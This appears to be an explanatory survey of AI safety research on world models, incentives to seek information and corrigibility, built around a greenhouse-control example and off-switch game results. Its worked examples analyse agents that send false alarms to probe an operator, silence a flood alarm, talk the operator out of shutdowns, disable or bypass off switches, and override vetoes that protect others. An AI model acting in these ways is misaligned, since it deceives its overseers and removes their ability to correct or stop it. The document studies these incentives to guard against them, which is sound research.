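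To find out how likely an action is to move the environment from one state to another, they give the agent an either-or goal. It must try the action $n$ times and bring about the change either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, and its first move commits it to one of the two. By varying $k$, they find the point at which the agent switches, which shows how often it expects the change to happen. If the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, on goals with up to $n$ steps, the error in the estimated probability is at most

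$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a change has a probability of one half, an agent that does half as well as possible on goals of 101 steps must have a model that gives this probability to within 0.1. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as their average performance was good.

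A local goal does not meet the conditions of this theorem, because the goals in the proof specify complete states of the environment, including everything outside the domain. Even if a program could achieve any sequence of temperatures under the glass, the theorem would not guarantee that the program had a model of the weather.

Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's goals reach only one step ahead, its choices need not reveal anything about how the environment works. But a short-sighted agent can still need to model the outside world. The agent in the 2024 theorem makes only one decision, but it needs a causal model because its environment keeps changing.

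### Do the theorems apply to agents with a limited view?

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees everything, which a program inside a greenhouse does not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption and also allows the agent to choose at random, provided its shortfall $\delta$ is below one half. The result holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals concern the true states. The agent must still know which outcome is more likely, although it may never find out whether it has succeeded. Cifuentes points out that this changes if the goals concern only what the agent observes. An agent can then be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and it is an open question which parts of that world it must know.

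*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives an answer that fits local goals better. In Nayebi's setup, an agent bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to a given observation, and it needs to do well only on average. Nayebi proves that even then, the agent's memory must distinguish between most pairs of histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

Suppose the greenhouse program's current readings are identical on two evenings, but the operator cut the power every night in the week before the first evening and never in the week before the second. The greenhouse has a one in four chance of staying warm until dawn on the first evening and a three in four chance on the second. A program that cannot tell the two histories apart must bet the same way on both evenings, so its average success rate will be a third below the best possible. To do well, it has to keep track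 of the operator's habits, even if all its bets concern the temperature inside.

But the theorem does not require the program to remember differences that never affect its bets. Nayebi stresses that the necessary internal structure depends on the tasks. Likewise, the information test gives no value to the football results, or to the storm once the frost is known. "World model" can therefore mean something quite limited. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is ambiguous and that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

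All these results concern information present in an agent's choices or memory. Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem does not show that the agent uses its model to plan.

### The internal model principle

Control theorists reached a similar idea decades earlier. According to the *internal model principle*, a controller that can fully counteract a class of outside disturbances must, under suitable assumptions, contain a model of whatever produces them. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setting. An environment acts on a *plant*, the thing to be controlled, and a controller observes and adjusts the plant. Neither the plant nor the controller affects the environment. Wherever the whole system starts, it must eventually reach a set of target states and stay there.

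In a greenhouse, the environment might be the daily cycle of sun and darkness, and the target a constant temperature. Once the controller holds the temperature perfectly steady, its thermometer no longer shows the cycle, so the controller must generate a matching rhythm of its own to keep cancelling it. This rhythm is a model as Baltieri and colleagues define the term, because each state of the environment corresponds to a state of the controller, and the correspondence holds as both change over time. Several states of the environment may share one controller state, so the model can leave out much of the detail.

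The principle requires a model of the world outside the domain, but only as much as is needed to account for the disturbances. The control theorist W. M. Wonham called the environment a "convenient fiction", a placeholder for the disturbances that the controller has to cancel. The principle also has strict conditions. The controller must succeed from every starting point, and Baltieri and colleagues find one of the standard assumptions hard to justify.

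The older slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system is stronger than its proof supports. Richens and colleagues object that, under the original 1970 theorem, a controller that always does the same thing would count as a model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version in which an observer can always *interpret* a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment. The interpretation need not use the real environment, and a simpler one may explain the regulator's behaviour just as well. A heater that follows a 24-hour rhythm could be interpreted as tracking the sun, though it may contain only a clock.

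## When does wanting to know become a reason to act outside?

The value of information compares an agent that observes a variable with one that doesn't, as if observing it required no action. In practice an agent often has to act, for example by opening a file, moving a sensor or asking a question, and these actions may change things outside its domain.

An agent may find a way to observe a variable that its diagram left out. Everitt and colleagues give the examples of a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards and a company that orders an extra market analysis before making a decision. Neither is trying to change what it observes. But peeking cheats the opponent, while the analysis may harm nobody. The information test can't distinguish these cases because it shows only that knowing would help.

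### Control for the sake of information

The calorie-recommending program from the 2019 paper would gain from controlling its user's exercise directly, because more exercise would make him fitter whatever the program recommended. It would also gain from upgrading the firmware of his fitness tracker, but only because a more accurate step count would improve its advice.

The firmware is an example of an *incentive to intervene for information*, a reason to change a variable only because the change makes a later decision better informed. In the diagram, two paths have to be present. One is a directed path to utility that passes through the decision:

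firmware → step count → recommendation → fitness

The other is a path that is not directed but stays open given what the program observes and decides:

firmware → step count ← exercise → fitness

The step count is a collider here, and the program observes it, so the path is open. This means the program can interpret the step count better if it knows how the tracker produces it. Direct control, by contrast, requires a directed path that avoids the decision, such as exercise → fitness. A variable may have both kinds of path. For example, a greenhouse lamp could warm the plants and also let a camera see them.

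An agent that wants a variable only for information has no use for setting its value. If the fitness program forced the step count to read 10,000 every day, the number would no longer reveal anything about exercise. Everitt and colleagues note that forcing the count to one value is always worth zero, although changing how the count depends on exercise can be worth something. Such an agent therefore has a reason to keep its instruments accurate, whereas an agent that valued a high reading for its own sake would have a reason to falsify them.

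Similarly, *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning* (2013), a paper on automated planning, represents the information that an action produces as a report, separate from the action's effects on the world. Without this separation, a planner could confuse a plan that makes something true with a plan that finds out whether it is true. Some actions, such as inspecting an object, only produce a report, while others also change the world.

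### Upgrading the weather station

In the simple frost example, frost comes on 30 per cent of nights, and growth is 8 with the heater on and either 10 or 0 with it off. Suppose the program gets its forecast from a weather station a mile away, and the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, on frosty and mild nights alike. It predicts frost on 38 per cent of nights, and the program then heats. It correctly predicts a mild night on 56 per cent of nights, and the program gets 10 with the heater off. On the remaining 6 per cent, frost arrives unannounced and the plants don't grow. The average is

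$$0.38 \times 8 + 0.56 \times 10 + 0.06 \times 0 = 8.64$$

The value is 8 with no forecast, 8.64 with this one and 9.4 with a perfect one, so making this forecast perfect is worth 0.76.

Partial improvements in accuracy can also be worth something. The forecast becomes useful once its accuracy $a$ is above about 63 per cent. From there the average is $5.6 + 3.8a$, so raising accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent adds 0.38 to the average.

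Now let the program make two decisions. At noon it can upgrade the station over a data link, which takes power from the plants' lamps. At dusk it reads the forecast and sets the heater. Leaving out the power cuts, the arrows are these:

- upgrade → station → forecast → heating → temperature → growth
- cold front → forecast, and cold front → frost → temperature
- upgrade → growth, for the lost lamplight

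The program gains by upgrading whenever the lost light costs less than 0.76 of growth.

The station and the forecast now lie on a directed path from the program's first decision to its utility, so both can have an instrumental control incentive. The definition confirms that they do, since the program's average utility would fall by 0.76 if it paid for the upgrade but the station kept working as before. The forecast can also have value of information for the heating decision, and does, because it comes after the upgrade decision and before the heating decision.

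The program still cannot affect the weather, because no arrow in the diagram leads from the upgrade to the frost. It has a reason to control a piece of equipment outside its domain, but only for the information that equipment can provide.

Whether the program has a reason at noon to improve the station depends on whether it will use the forecast at dusk. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates this kind of dependence with a combination lock that opens at 9-9. An agent has an incentive to control the second digit if it sets the first to 9, but not if it sets the first to 8, because then the lock stays shut regardless. Likewise, a program that heated every night whatever the forecast would gain nothing from a better station. To rule out an incentive at one decision, Carey treats all the other decisions as chance nodes and applies the test for a single decision.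 That doesn't rule out the incentive here, because the path through the forecast remains.

Giving an agent information can remove its reason to go and get it. If the program already knew for certain whether frost was coming, the procedure of van Merwijk and colleagues would delete the link from the forecast to the heating. The upgrade would then affect growth only by dimming the lamps, so the program would lose its reason for it.

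The program's short horizon also limits how much growth it will give up for an upgrade. An upgrade that reduced growth by 2.0 would make up the loss on the third night, but a program that values only tonight's growth would turn it down.

### Who bears the cost of looking?

A local goal counts the costs of information only where they fall inside the domain. If the forecast from source $r$ has accuracy $a_r$, and getting it costs the plants $c_r$, the program compares sources by

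$$V(a_r) - c_r$$

where $V(a_r)$ is its average growth with a forecast of that accuracy. Harm to anyone outside doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose the program has two ways to get a perfect forecast. It can compute one from its own sensors, which takes enough power from the lamps to lower its score by 0.5. Or it can take over the weather station's whole radio link for the night, which lowers its score by 0.1 but silences a flood alarm that uses the same link. The program would score 8.9 with the first option and 9.3 with the second, so it takes over the link. The number of people the alarm protects doesn't change this choice, because it doesn't affect the program's score.

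The program has no instrumental control incentive on the alarm, because no path leads from the alarm to growth. For such cases, Carey defines an *impact incentive*, which is present when every optimal policy moves a variable more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would have left it, whether or not the agent gains from the change. The graphical test requires only that both the variable and a utility lie downstream of the decision. Carey's example is a recommender system that changes its users' opinions as a side effect, because the videos they most like to click on happen to be persuasive.

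The source that puts the least burden on the greenhouse can be harmless. Reading a public forecast takes almost no resources inside or outside the greenhouse, and a program that could get all it needed that way would have no reason to touch the radio link. But the program's choice is still biased towards sources that harm others. If two sources are equally accurate and impose the same total burden, it will choose the one that puts more of the burden on other people, because it counts any burden shifted outside the greenhouse as a saving.

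Careful learning wouldn't correct this. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) distinguishes safe exploration, which means avoiding harmful actions during training, from the side-effects problem, which means removing the incentive to take them. The greenhouse program might know exactly what the flood alarm is for, but its utility function gives that knowledge no weight.

Harm outside the greenhouse can still affect the program's choice if it leads to less growth that night. Suppose the operator would cut the power if she noticed before dawn that the alarm was silent, leaving growth at 2. The program would then prefer its own sensors if the chance of her noticing was above about 5.5 per cent. If she found out the next morning, the night's growth would not be affected. This kind of deterrence also means that the program would gain from controlling whether she notices.

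The planning paper has the same limitation by design. It penalizes a sensing action for what the planner must do to make the sensor work and for how the side effects change the rest of the plan, so side effects that don't change the plan carry no penalty.

### When information isn't worth getting

An agent often does best by not gathering information about the outside world. A program with no connection to the weather station can't upgrade it, however much better data would help, and for a program with a connection, the upgrade may take more resources than the data is worth. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) gives conditions under which information doesn't improve an organism's expected reproductive success. If collecting the information also reduces that success, the organism is better off not collecting it.

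*Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies agents that see the reward for an action only if they accept a penalty. Its algorithms decide how often to observe rewards based on the size of the penalty, the estimated value of the information and the number of rounds left in which to use it. They are meant to avoid observing rewards in situations the agent will pass through whatever it does, since knowing those rewards can't change its choices.

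One of the estimates in that work leaves out the possibility of gathering more information later, which can make an agent too reluctant to seek information now. In the frost example, a forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing on its own. But if the program has two such forecasts with independent errors and both predict a mild night, the chance of frost drops to 0.16, low enough to switch the heater off. Together the two forecasts are worth 0.12. An agent that valued them one at a time would never seek the first, but one that planned ahead might. It would therefore have reasons to act outside that testing each source separately would not reveal.

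### Learning by disturbing

An agent can learn about something by improving an instrument, as in the station upgrade, or by acting on the thing itself and watching what happens. Engineers have studied the second approach since A. A. Feldbaum, who observed that a controller of an uncertain process has to steer the process towards its target and also probe it to learn how it behaves. He called this *dual control*. According to *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024), reinforcement learning researchers know the tension between these two tasks as the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

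Probing helps only if a later decision can use the result. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) works backwards from a controller's final step, where the best action involves no probing because no decisions follow. A controller that looks only one step ahead treats every step as the last, so it never probes on purpose. The greenhouse program has no reason to experiment when it sets the heater at dusk for the whole night. If it could also act at noon, it would have a reason to experiment then, because it could use the result at dusk. A short time horizon doesn't prevent probing as long as the agent makes at least two decisions within it.

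Even with many decisions ahead, probing sometimes gains nothing. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse studied systems that respond linearly to control and have a penalty that grows with the square of the error. As Corva (2026) explains in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, they found that if the controller's actions can't change how accurately it knows the system's state, the best controller treats its estimate as the truth and never experiments. They also claimed the converse, but Derpich and Yüksel later found a counterexample, in which the best controller ignores its uncertainty even though its actions affect that uncertainty.

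The condition fails easily, because most sensors work better in some places than in others. In Corva's smallest example, an agent is about to move to one of two positions. Its uncertainty about its exact position has a variance of 2 either way. Its sensor has an error variance of $1 + x^2$ at position $x$, which comes to 1 if it stays near 0 and 5 if it goes to 2. The information it can expect from the next reading is

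$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2+R}{R}$$

where $R$ is the error variance of the sensor. That gives about 0.55 units if the agent stays and 0.17 if it moves. If the error variance were the same everywhere, both positions would yield the same information, and the agent would have no reason to choose between them on that account. People make the same kind of choice when they walk closer to read a sign. Corva's agent values information in itself, though. The greenhouse program values only growth, so it would move a sensor only if the better reading could change how it heats.

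Probing is more serious when the target is a person. In the earlier power-cut example, the program averages 7.6 without knowing the operator's plan and 9.1 when it knows the plan.

Suppose the program can send her a false equipment alarm in the afternoon. If she is planning a cut, she comes to check the meter, and otherwise she ignores the alarm. Her reaction therefore reveals her plan. Learning the plan is worth 1.5 to the program, and her wasted trip takes nothing away from that. The alarm's purpose is to get this information, not to bring her to the meter or change her mind.

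The alarm might still change her mind. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, warns that exploring how others behave may change their behaviour in unintended ways, and that the long-term drawbacks are unknown at first. If the false alarm provoked the operator into a cut on one in ten of the nights when she hadn't planned one, the program would average 8.54, still well above 7.6. The alarm would stop being worthwhile only if it provoked her on more than about 27 per cent of those nights. The program would therefore accept a good deal of disruption, including some to its own power supply, to find out what she intends.

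### Tampering to learn what somebody wants

An agent can have a reason to disturb people for information even when it fully shares their goals. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study a human and an AI assistant who receive the same reward. Only the human knows what that reward depends on, and each may see only part of the situation. They count an action by the assistant as interfering with the human's observations if it gives her strictly less information about the world than another available action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward.

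In one example, an assistant learns a woman's preferences by watching her pick one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the processor's brand. Today both computers have ordinary processors, so the assistant would learn only which brand she prefers. Later it will have to choose between the two kinds for her. If it makes one of today's computers look like a graphics machine, it can learn from her choice which kind she prefers.

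The assistant gives up a little of her reward to learn something more useful. Suppose the right brand today is worth 1 to her and the right kind later is worth 10. If the assistant leaves the display alone, she gets the right brand, but the assistant guesses the kind correctly only half the time, for an average of 6. If it falsifies the display, she gets the right brand only half the time but always gets the right kind later, for an average of 10.5.

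This incentive depends on her acting *naively*, meaning that she chooses whatever looks best at the moment. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal pair of strategies involves either a human who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes. Letting the assistant send her messages doesn't change this, because she already has the missing information.

They identify several conditions under which interference becomes unnecessary:

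- She has no private information that the assistant needs.
- She plays optimally, using her choice as a code. For instance, she could pick the first computer if she prefers graphics chips, whichever of the two she likes better. Emmons and colleagues think this implausible, because she and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand.
- She and the assistant can send each other messages freely. She can then keep choosing naively and simply say what she prefers.

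The result for free messages guarantees that at least one best solution involves no interference, but other equally good solutions may involve it. Real messages also take time. In the numerical example, asking her would yield 11 minus a penalty for the question, so an assistant that served her perfectly would ask only if that penalty were less than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues say they have in mind assistants that make many decisions, where asking about each one would be a burden. Their simulations cover two other motives for interference, passing on what the assistant knows and compensating for human error, so only the proof and the example support the claim that an assistant might interfere in order to learn preferences.

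Unlike this assistant, the greenhouse program doesn't share its operator's goals. The assistant's reward is the same as its user's, so it counts the harm its tampering does her and won't deceive her if the deception would harm her more than the knowledge would help. The greenhouse program has no such limit on sending false alarms. Letting the operator send it messages is also less certain to help. The assistant's user gains by telling it what she wants, but the greenhouse operator may prefer to keep her plans from a program that could use them against her. As long as she does, the program still has a reason to send false alarms.

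## Does knowing about its overseers make an agent resist them or defer to them?

Once the program has learned its operator's plans, from a false alarm or from her calendar, it could prepare for her to cut the power or persuade her not to. If her plans reflect something she knows about the plants, it may do best to let her go ahead.

### Knowing when interference pays

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the operator plans to cut the power at midnight. At dusk the program has three options:

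- It can carry on as usual. Growth is 10 if the power stays on and 0 if it goes off.
- It can preheat the greenhouse. Growth is 7 either way.
- It can talk the operator out of any cut she is planning. This always works, but composing the messages takes power from the lamps, so growth is 7.5.

If the program can't see the operator's plan, it does best by carrying on, which averages 0.8 × 10 = 8, and it never interferes with her. If it can see the plan, it carries on when she doesn't plan to cut the power and talks her out of it when she does, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 9.5. Seeing the plan raises the program's average by 1.5, but it also means the operator never gets to cut the power when she wants to.

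The danger depends on what the program can do with the information, not on how much the information is worth. Suppose the program can't send messages. If it can't see the plan, it still carries on and averages 8. If it can, it preheats when a cut is coming and averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4, so seeing the plan is worth 1.4. That is almost the same value as before, but the operator loses nothing. If preheating gave a growth of 7.9 instead of 7, seeing the plan would be worth 1.58, which is more than it was worth to the program that could send messages, and the operator would still lose nothing.

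The causal diagram shows this difference, since the program can have an instrumental control incentive over the power supply only if it has the message line. But the diagram doesn't show when the program will act on the incentive. By Carey and colleagues' definition, the incentive is present even when the program can't see the plan and leaves the operator alone. If the supply were what it would be after the operator was persuaded, and nothing else changed, average growth would rise from 8 to 10. The program forgoes this gain because sending the messages would reduce growth by 2.5. The gain comes entirely from one night in five, when growth would rise by 10. A program that knows the plan can send its messages only on those nights, much as some trained models single out susceptible users.

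Information can also reduce interference. If the chance of a planned cut were 0.3, a program that couldn't see the plan would do best to send its messages every night, including the 70 per cent of nights when the operator planned no cut. A program that could see the plan would send none on those nights. In the earlier power-cut example, where the messages worked only half the time, seeing the plan removed the reason to send any.

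In all these cases, a planned cut is an obstacle to the program and gives it no evidence that carrying on would be bad for the plants. But an overseer's wish to stop an agent can be evidence that carrying on would be bad for the agent's own goals, and then knowing about her gives the agent a reason to defer.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot moves first. It can take the action it has in mind without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot and the human receive the same payoff, but only she knows what the action is worth.

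Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields 2 on average. If the robot waits for a rational human, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference of 4 is the value of her information. In general, if $U$ is what the action is worth, the robot's incentive to wait for a rational human is

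$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\}$$

The first term is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting at once. Here they are 6 and 4. Neither can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting for a rational human. Even a robot that was 99 per cent sure the action was good would gain 0.1 by waiting.

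This works only if her decision depends on what the action is worth. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would yield 1 and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who compare such a switch to lightning, show that a robot never gains by waiting for a random interruption instead of choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

Even if the human chooses wrongly 5 per cent of the time, waiting yields 0.6 × 9.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 5.5, still well above the 2 from acting at once. But if the robot becomes 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once yields 9.8 and waiting yields 9.4, so the robot stops deferring. In this example, it defers only as long as it is more likely to be wrong than the human is.

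A more realistic human makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. For this case Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about the action's worth follows a normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The incentive to wait is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

where $\dot{\pi}$ is how quickly the chance that she allows the action rises with its worth, and $C$ is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The last term is what her overrides would lose if they were random. The term before it is what the robot gains because they aren't random, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about its task and a passenger whose decisions are poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

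Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Giving it more uncertainty than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

The game also assigns no penalty for using the human's attention. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a penalty for deferring. If the human is rational and there is no uncertainty, deferring yields the payoff of the better option, acting or switching off, minus the penalty, so it is never the best choice. In the numerical example, a robot 60 per cent sure of its action would accept a penalty of up to 4 to consult a rational human, but a robot 99 per cent sure would accept no more than 0.1.

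### When the agent no longer needs to ask

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what its action is worth only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if it had another source, it might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide. With the human who errs 5 per cent of the time, the robot gets 5.5 by waiting. If it disabled the switch and found out the truth for itself, it would get 6 minus any payoff lost through the inquiry, so it would disable the switch if that loss were less than 0.5. Deference therefore depends on which sources of information the agent has, as *The Veto Variable* points out.

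A broader version of this objection is called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as MIRI's response to CHAI. MIRI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation, and CHAI is Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which favours agents that are uncertain about human preferences.

Suppose an AI is unsure which of three goals is right but believes that humans, left to themselves, will tend to pursue the right one. Letting them switch it off may then look better to the AI than pursuing a compromise between the three. But if the AI is much more capable than the humans, it looks better still to stay on, watch them until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown even before it has learned anything.

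Making the AI's uncertainty about the right goal harder to resolve doesn't solve the problem. An AI that can learn the goal from human behaviour can stop deferring once it has done so. If human behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, the AI has no reason to defer to it and will treat its mixture of possible goals as a single fixed goal.

A person's behaviour may not fully reveal her goal, even when she acts perfectly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses an assistant that infers a person's goal by assuming that she acts as she would alone. Suppose only one action is best for her real goal, while that action and one other are tied for best under a rival goal. If the assistant starts out considering the two goals equally likely, and assumes that people choose at random between tied actions, seeing her take the shared action makes it only two thirds sure of her real goal. If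 the shared action were the only best one under both goals, the assistant would learn nothing about which goal she has. In the paper's solution, the person chooses actions partly to teach the assistant her goal, and the assistant interprets them with that in mind.

Those who favour uncertain agents reply to the problem of fully updated deference that if an agent really has learned what humans want and can achieve it better than they can, it is right not to defer. Shutting it down would be a mistake by the humans' own standards. On this view, the danger comes from an agent whose starting beliefs exclude the right goal. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI set on filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about which colour people prefer, so it would have a reason to ask them about that but no reason to listen if they objected to the paperclips.

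This reply is right about where the problem lies, but people still need an off switch, mainly in case the designers got something wrong. It may also be a long time before an AI has learned all it can about what people want, and until then its uncertainty gives it a reason to listen to them.

### An off switch for a faulty agent

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs games in which the designers get something wrong. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In Carey's games, a human recommends an action at each step, and the AI system decides whether to follow her advice.

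The system can take a safe path, worth 1, or a risky path, worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The human knows which value the risky path has. In nine cases out of ten, the system has the correct reward function. In the tenth, a sign error makes it value the risky path at either 2 or 54. It then takes the risky path whatever the human recommends, since both values are better than 1. In one case out of 20, the system has the error and the risky path is worth −50, which by itself lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

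Adding a shutdown button partway along the risky path doesn't help. The faulty system may learn something from the human's instruction to shut down about whether the path is worth 2 or 54, but it prefers either value to shutting down.

The result changes if the designers hard-code the system to obey the button. The human can then recommend the safe path and order a shutdown if the system takes the other one, which yields an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the system can bypass the point where the button works, it will, and the average is negative again. Carey also considers compensating the system for whatever it would lose by shutting down. This is fragile because the system leaves the button alone only if avoiding it would bring at least a slight loss. If the system would gain slightly, perhaps by using the button's parts for something else, it avoids the button.

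Another proposed safeguard has the system obey the human for a trial period while it checks how well it can predict the human's recommendations. Carey describes a system that mistakes two different actions for one. During the trial, the human always recommends the better action, and the system counts each recommendation as a correct prediction. After the trial, the system always performs the worse action. If the better action were to shut down, the system would permanently ignore the shutdown button.

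Carey concludes that an off switch should work even if the rest of the system contains errors. It should be a small module whose code people can verify, and the system should have no reason to remove it. Carey thought such a design feasible but left it to later work. The examples show that the guarantee in the off-switch game fails when the agent's beliefs about its reward are wrong, even if the agent is uncertain about other things. However, they rest on one very large error and don't show how common such errors would be.

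### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human is still rational and still shares the AI's payoff, but each may know things the other doesn't.

In one example, the human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

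| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the human can decide based only on her software version. She allows the code on version 2.0 and blocks it on version 1.0, where running it would lose 1 on average. The average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The AI bypasses the human, even though she is perfectly rational and shares its goals, because she would otherwise block legacy code that works on her machine.

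Garber and colleagues prove that if one side's observations add nothing to what the other side already knows, the better-informed side can make every decision without any loss. An AI can therefore always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer to a human who knows nothing more than it does.

Between these extremes, the AI can become less deferential when the human learns more or when the AI learns less. Garber and colleagues give an example of each. In a version of the file game with three operating systems, the AI always waits if the human knows only the first digit of her version number, but runs one type of code without asking if she knows the full number. In the other example, a bug-fixing assistant that can distinguish "few", "some" and "many" bugs acts alone only when there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it acts alone when there are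 some bugs as well.

This happens because waiting is itself a signal. In the original file game, the AI waits only when the code is modern, so a human who is asked for permission can infer that it is. Giving the human or the AI new information changes which combinations of circumstances the two can single out for action, and the best way to do so may require more waiting or less.

For the same reason, letting the AI send a short message can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the AI faces either a common situation or one of two rare ones. With no messages, it always defers to the human, for an average payoff of 7.5. If it can send one of two messages, it uses them to tell the human which rare situation it is in and handles the common situation alone, which raises the average to 9.75. If the rare situations together come up 2 per cent of the time, the AI now defers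 only 2 per cent of the time. With three messages it can report everything it sees, and it can go back to always deferring, with an average payoff of 10.25.

In the model's terms, none of this is bad for the human, since the AI bypasses her only when that raises their shared payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may omit some of what she cares about, in which case an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise it is still a concern. Their results cover a single round in which asking carries no penalty, and they leave open whether cases like their examples are common in practice. They also consider a human who infers nothing from the AI's decision to wait. Giving her better information can make the outcome worse for her, so an AI serving her could have an incentive to keep her less informed.

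*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a game in which a human and an AI each have private information, with one penalty for asking and another for overseeing. If the AI asks and the human steps in, the pair gains the value of her correction minus both penalties. If it asks and she trusts it, they lose only the penalty for asking. In a version with an off switch and two possible private signals for the AI, there is one signal on which the AI should never ask. If it asked on both, the human couldn't tell which signal it had seen and would have to make the same correction for both.

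Other recent work examines reasons to defer that don't depend on doubt about what the human wants. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses whether to act or ask, and a human chooses whether to trust or oversee. If the human always oversees, and can only permit the action or shut the AI down, the choices are the same as in the off-switch game, but the AI's reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned to expect. *The Veto Variable* discusses Paul Christiano's suggestion that training could make deference stable by rewarding it and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown.

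In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi builds deference into the agent's utility function. The agent has separate utilities for deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and its task, weighted so that each takes strict priority over those after it. Nayebi proves that such an agent is exactly corrigible in one round of the partially observable game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also advocates utilities of this kind, in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. But an agent with Nayebi's utilities would not have a local goal, because it would value its overseer's control as well as the state of its domain.

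### How much deference survives a local goal?

The greenhouse program is certain that its goal is growth, but it can still be unsure what will make the plants grow. That uncertainty gives it some reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew exactly what a human wanted might lack an important fact that she knew.

Suppose the ordinary heating schedule gives a growth of 5, and a new one gives 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. If the program uses the new schedule without asking, growth averages 6. The operator has examined the plants and knows whether the new schedule will work. If she allows or blocks it purely on that basis, growth averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, so the program gains 2 by deferring to her.

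But she may have reasons unrelated to the plants. Suppose the new schedule produces smoke, and on some nights the wind carries it to a school next door. If she decided only by the wind, and blocked the schedule on half the nights, deferring would average 5.5, and the program would do better to bypass her if it could. An assistant that shared her goals would treat her veto as evidence that the schedule was a bad idea, because harm to the school would count against it. The greenhouse program has no goal involving the school, so it would treat the same veto as a random interruption.

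If her reasons are mixed, the school is protected because the program can't tell which reason is behind a veto. Suppose the smoke reaches the school on a quarter of nights, and on those nights she blocks the schedule regardless of the state of the plants. On other nights she decides by the plants. Deferring to her earns the program an average of 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 8 = 7.25, which is better than 6, so it accepts all her vetoes, including the ones that have nothing to do with growth. It would stop deferring only if the smoke reached the school on more than two thirds of nights.

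If the program can find out where the smoke is going, it still defers to the operator when the smoke misses the school, but when the smoke reaches the school it bypasses her and uses the new schedule. Its average rises by only 0.25, to 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 8 = 7.5. The only effect of the information is that the program overrides the operator on exactly the nights when she is protecting somebody else.

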